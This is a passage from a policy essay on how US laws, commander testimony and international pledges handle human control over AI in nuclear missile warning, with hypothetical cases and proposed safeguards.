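How early in the warning process the commitment applies depends on the word "critical", which neither text defines. Ground software has automatically discarded weak satellite signals for decades, without anyone looking at each one. On a strict reading, discarding a signal is a critical action, because a president cannot consider a missile that nobody reported. But officials almost certainly don't count it as one, so the commitment has always had an unstated threshold for what is critical.

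In his written statement of March 2026, Correll said instead that AI would not replace human decision-making critical to "advising and executing" presidential directives. A sensor or a database can inform a president, but normally a commander or an official does the advising. Cotton had said a person would take part in certain actions, while Correll said AI would not replace human decisions. Correll's wording would allow engineers to swap a fixed threshold for a learned filter, because that replaces no human decision. It might not allow a filter to take over an operator's judgement about whether a track was real, if that judgement counts as critical to advice.

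Correll's statement therefore gives the public a weaker assurance about warning data than Cotton's did. It does not show that STRATCOM has changed its rules or handed any step to AI. A commander's prepared testimony is not an order, his staff may have changed the phrase for style, and classified instructions may be more exact. Omitting a phrase also need not mean a change in policy. The United States included the "informing and executing" commitment in a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and left it out of the November version, yet Cotton was still repeating it in 2025. Senators could settle the matter by asking Correll whether a person must still validate every missile warning before it reaches the president.

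### Section 1638

The main US statute on the subject is Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Its policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it lists three ways that could happen.

The rules on human control cover how weapons systems function. For example, AI in a missile's electronics must not make the safety devices less reliable. The rules also cover the validation of communications from command authorities, meaning the codes and checks a launch crew uses to confirm that an order is genuine. The last safeguard is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", such as a crew turning its keys.

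All three safeguards protect weapons and orders, but they don't address whether the attack that prompted an order is real. If a false warning persuaded a president to launch, none of the safeguards would have failed, because the order would be genuine, the crews would act deliberately and the missiles would work as designed.

A lawyer could argue that confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor is a nuclear safeguard, since Congress did not define the term. The rest of the section makes that reading harder to support. It mentions early warning networks only in a "sense of Congress", a non-binding opinion. There, Congress presents the networks as an opportunity for AI to strengthen security, but urges "particular care" to avoid compromising the country's most critical strategic assets.

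Section 1638 does not mention ITW/AA, but Congress has been more explicit about warning in other laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1644 of the fiscal 2022 act ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and ITW/AA, partly to prevent inadvertent nuclear use.

Section 1638 is law, but it is a statement of policy with little force. It contains no penalty, reporting duty, test or funding condition, and Congress wrote "should" rather than "shall". Officials who object to a project and legislators who question one can still quote it, which gives it some practical value.

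Supporters consider the provision a real advance. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, calls it the first US policy on AI in NC3. Encode presents it as a compromise in which AI may enter early warning while people keep final authority over nuclear use. That describes the aim fairly, but the group's statement that the measure "ensures" better human decisions goes further than the text.

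### The fiscal 2026 and 2027 acts

General rules on military AI now apply to warning data more directly than the nuclear rule does. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes some of these rules, none specific to nuclear command. Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI and machine-learning systems the Pentagon uses, covering risks such as data poisoning and unauthorised access. The policy would cover a machine-learning filter in a missile-warning station.

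Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. Section 6603 calls for standards to test the performance and safety of publicly available models in classified settings, which could matter for a language model that summarises intelligence. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, these provisions concern the quality and security of the software and do not specify who must see or approve its output.

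The fiscal 2027 legislation began with stronger proposals. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's ban would not apply to early warning or to the advice a president receives, and the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

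Supporters of a launch ban want a statute because it would bind future presidents as well as the current one and is harder to reverse than a policy document. One objection is that the ban forbids something no US official has proposed. Another is that automation may become necessary. The deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that shrinking warning times might require an AI system with responses chosen in advance, so that an enemy could not win by striking before a president had time to act.

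A subcommittee draft published by the House Armed Services Committee instead proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. MeriTalk reported that the reporting programme was still in the bill when the House advanced it in July. The vote was 216 to 212, according to *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (Salem, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed.

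The latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, when it was still a bill. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that the two chambers have negotiated the text. Its research provisions include a pilot programme on automated tools for securing the data in AI systems and a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem". Committee proposals often change or are dropped in negotiation, so the Senate panel's launch ban has no legal force unless it is in the act that the president signs.

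### International commitments

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked Section 1638 to this shared position. The understanding mattered because Washington had been trying to discuss the subject with other nuclear powers, and China had now publicly accepted the principle. But it is not a treaty, has no means of verification and covers only the decision. If China is moving towards launching on warning, as US officials believe, its leaders' decision would depend heavily on warning data, which the understanding does not cover.

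Britain and France made a broader promise in a joint paper with the United States for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Correll's change of wording does not alter that pledge. Britain's defence AI strategy of the same year is narrower and promises human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Under that strategy, a prime minister could still rely on a summary that no person had checked.

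In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. More than 110 countries voted for it, over 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the vote mainly shows how far apart the two sides are.

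The case for the resolution is that countries without nuclear weapons would suffer from a war begun by mistake but have no part in designing the systems that might cause one. The resolution also covers more of the process leading to a launch than a promise about the launch decision does. A nuclear-armed state might object that "command, control and communication systems" includes harmless uses, such as software that detects network intruders, and that treating all integration as a risk ignores cases where AI could prevent a false alarm. It might also doubt that its rivals would comply.

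### Three cases

The table applies the public American wording to three ways AI could affect a warning. The entries are interpretations, and classified rules may be clearer.

| What the AI does | "Informing" (2022 and 2025) | "Advising" (2026) | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters out a faint detection | Covered only if filtering counts as critical | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Ranks two conflicting reports | Covered, and a person takes part | Covered if the ranking replaces an officer's judgement | Not covered |
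| Writes the summary read to the president | Covered, and a person takes part | Covered, but easy to satisfy | Not covered |

Suppose a satellite detects a dim moving object, and a learned filter classifies it as sunlight reflecting off cloud and removes it. No human is in the loop for that detection, because the operator on duty sees the same screen whether the filter has removed a reflection or a missile. Engineers and officials made decisions about that type of signal when they trained and approved the filter, but that was months earlier.

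A usable rule on human control has to state where human review begins, because review is practical at some stages of the processing and impossible at others. The Space Force's false-track filter would remove about 173 tracks a day, which an analyst spending 30 seconds on each could review in about an hour and a half. But in the illustrative sensor described earlier, noise alone crosses a 5-sigma threshold about 25,000 times a day, and reviewing one day's crossings at the same pace would take more than 200 hours.

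Six minutes after a suspected launch, an infrared satellite might indicate a missile while a radar shows nothing. Software rates the radar as more reliable and puts its report at the top of the screen. The warning crew and the NORAD commander are both in the loop. They can see both reports and their order, but probably not why the software ranked them that way.

In this example the ranking is wrong. On Blair's timeline the radar could not detect the missile before minute ten, so its report is not evidence against an attack. If the display showed when the radar should first detect the object, an officer could overrule the software within seconds. If it showed only a reliability score, the officer would be allowed to disagree but would have no obvious reason to, and experiments on automation bias suggest that some people would accept the software's ranking. This arrangement would still satisfy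 every public commitment, because a person would have made the assessment.

**The president's summary.** STRATCOM's commander reads the president a summary that a language model wrote from warning data and intelligence reports. At least two people are in the loop, since the commander advises and the president decides. The president hears the summary but does not see the sensor displays, which the commander may have on another screen.

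Blair allows about a minute for this briefing, enough for roughly 150 spoken words on both the threat and the possible responses. The advice therefore depends heavily on what is left out, which here the model's output determines. Checking ten statements against the original data at ten seconds each would take longer than reading them aloud. A commander who had followed the event from the start could compare the summary with what he already knew, but one who had just joined the call might have no other information. Correll's promise about advice fits this case best, but a commander who read the text out unchanged could still say he had decided to use it.

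### Making control operational

In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued that security agreements must turn human launch authority from a broad political principle into operational safeguards. The Senate committee's draft framework for autonomous weapons and military AI suggests what such safeguards could look like. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and fall back on manual control. The system would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

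These requirements would need some changes to suit missile warning. A shutdown switch is little help to an operator who doesn't know the filter has removed something, so records and visibility matter more. The equivalent of a target-selection record would list every track the software rejected, along with the data it used and the version that was running. A near miss could include any case in which a crew found that an AI output contradicted a working sensor, even if no alarm followed.

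A clearer rule could also drop the word "critical" and name the steps of the ITW/AA process. For example, it could let software carry out surveillance and correlation but require a person to validate each warning and make each assessment with the original reports from both types of sensor in view. Any text written by AI would stay labeled all the way to the president, which would meet Shanahan's demand for disclosure. Testers would then have specific requirements to check. The Senate draft gives much of the testing of autonomous weapons and military AI to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. A detailed rule would achieve little without the staff to test compliance.

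The most immediate objection is that disclosure could help an enemy. A list of rejected tracks would show which missiles American software tends to miss, and even a public rule that names the human steps might show whom to distract or deceive. The government could limit the harm by publishing the rule but keeping the thresholds, records and test results classified, with access for a few members of Congress. The public would then have to trust those members, as it already does with much nuclear oversight.

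Verification is harder, especially between rivals. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they have nothing similar to count in software, and a government could change its software the day after an inspection. A government could also show visitors an officer at a console without showing whether that officer ever overrules the machine. States could still exchange written declarations of the steps at which a person must act. A government could easily lie in its declaration, but an honest declaration would give its own officials grounds to refuse a project that broke it. Governments could also agree to contact each other quickly about false alarms, which would help even if neither side disclosed its software.

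The remaining objection is that safeguards would deprive the United States of an advantage. Correll told the August conference in Tampa that the military must adopt AI for decision and warfighting advantage, GovCIO Media & Research reported. He also said it must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. Records of what the software did would help with that. Requiring people to validate and assess warnings would not slow the present system, because people already do both, but it would limit how much time AI could save in future. On Blair's timeline, about three minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' confidence report, so removing the requirement for people at that stage could save at most those three minutes. That is a small part of a missile's half-hour flight from Russia, but a fifth of the 15 minutes that one from a nearby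 submarine might take.
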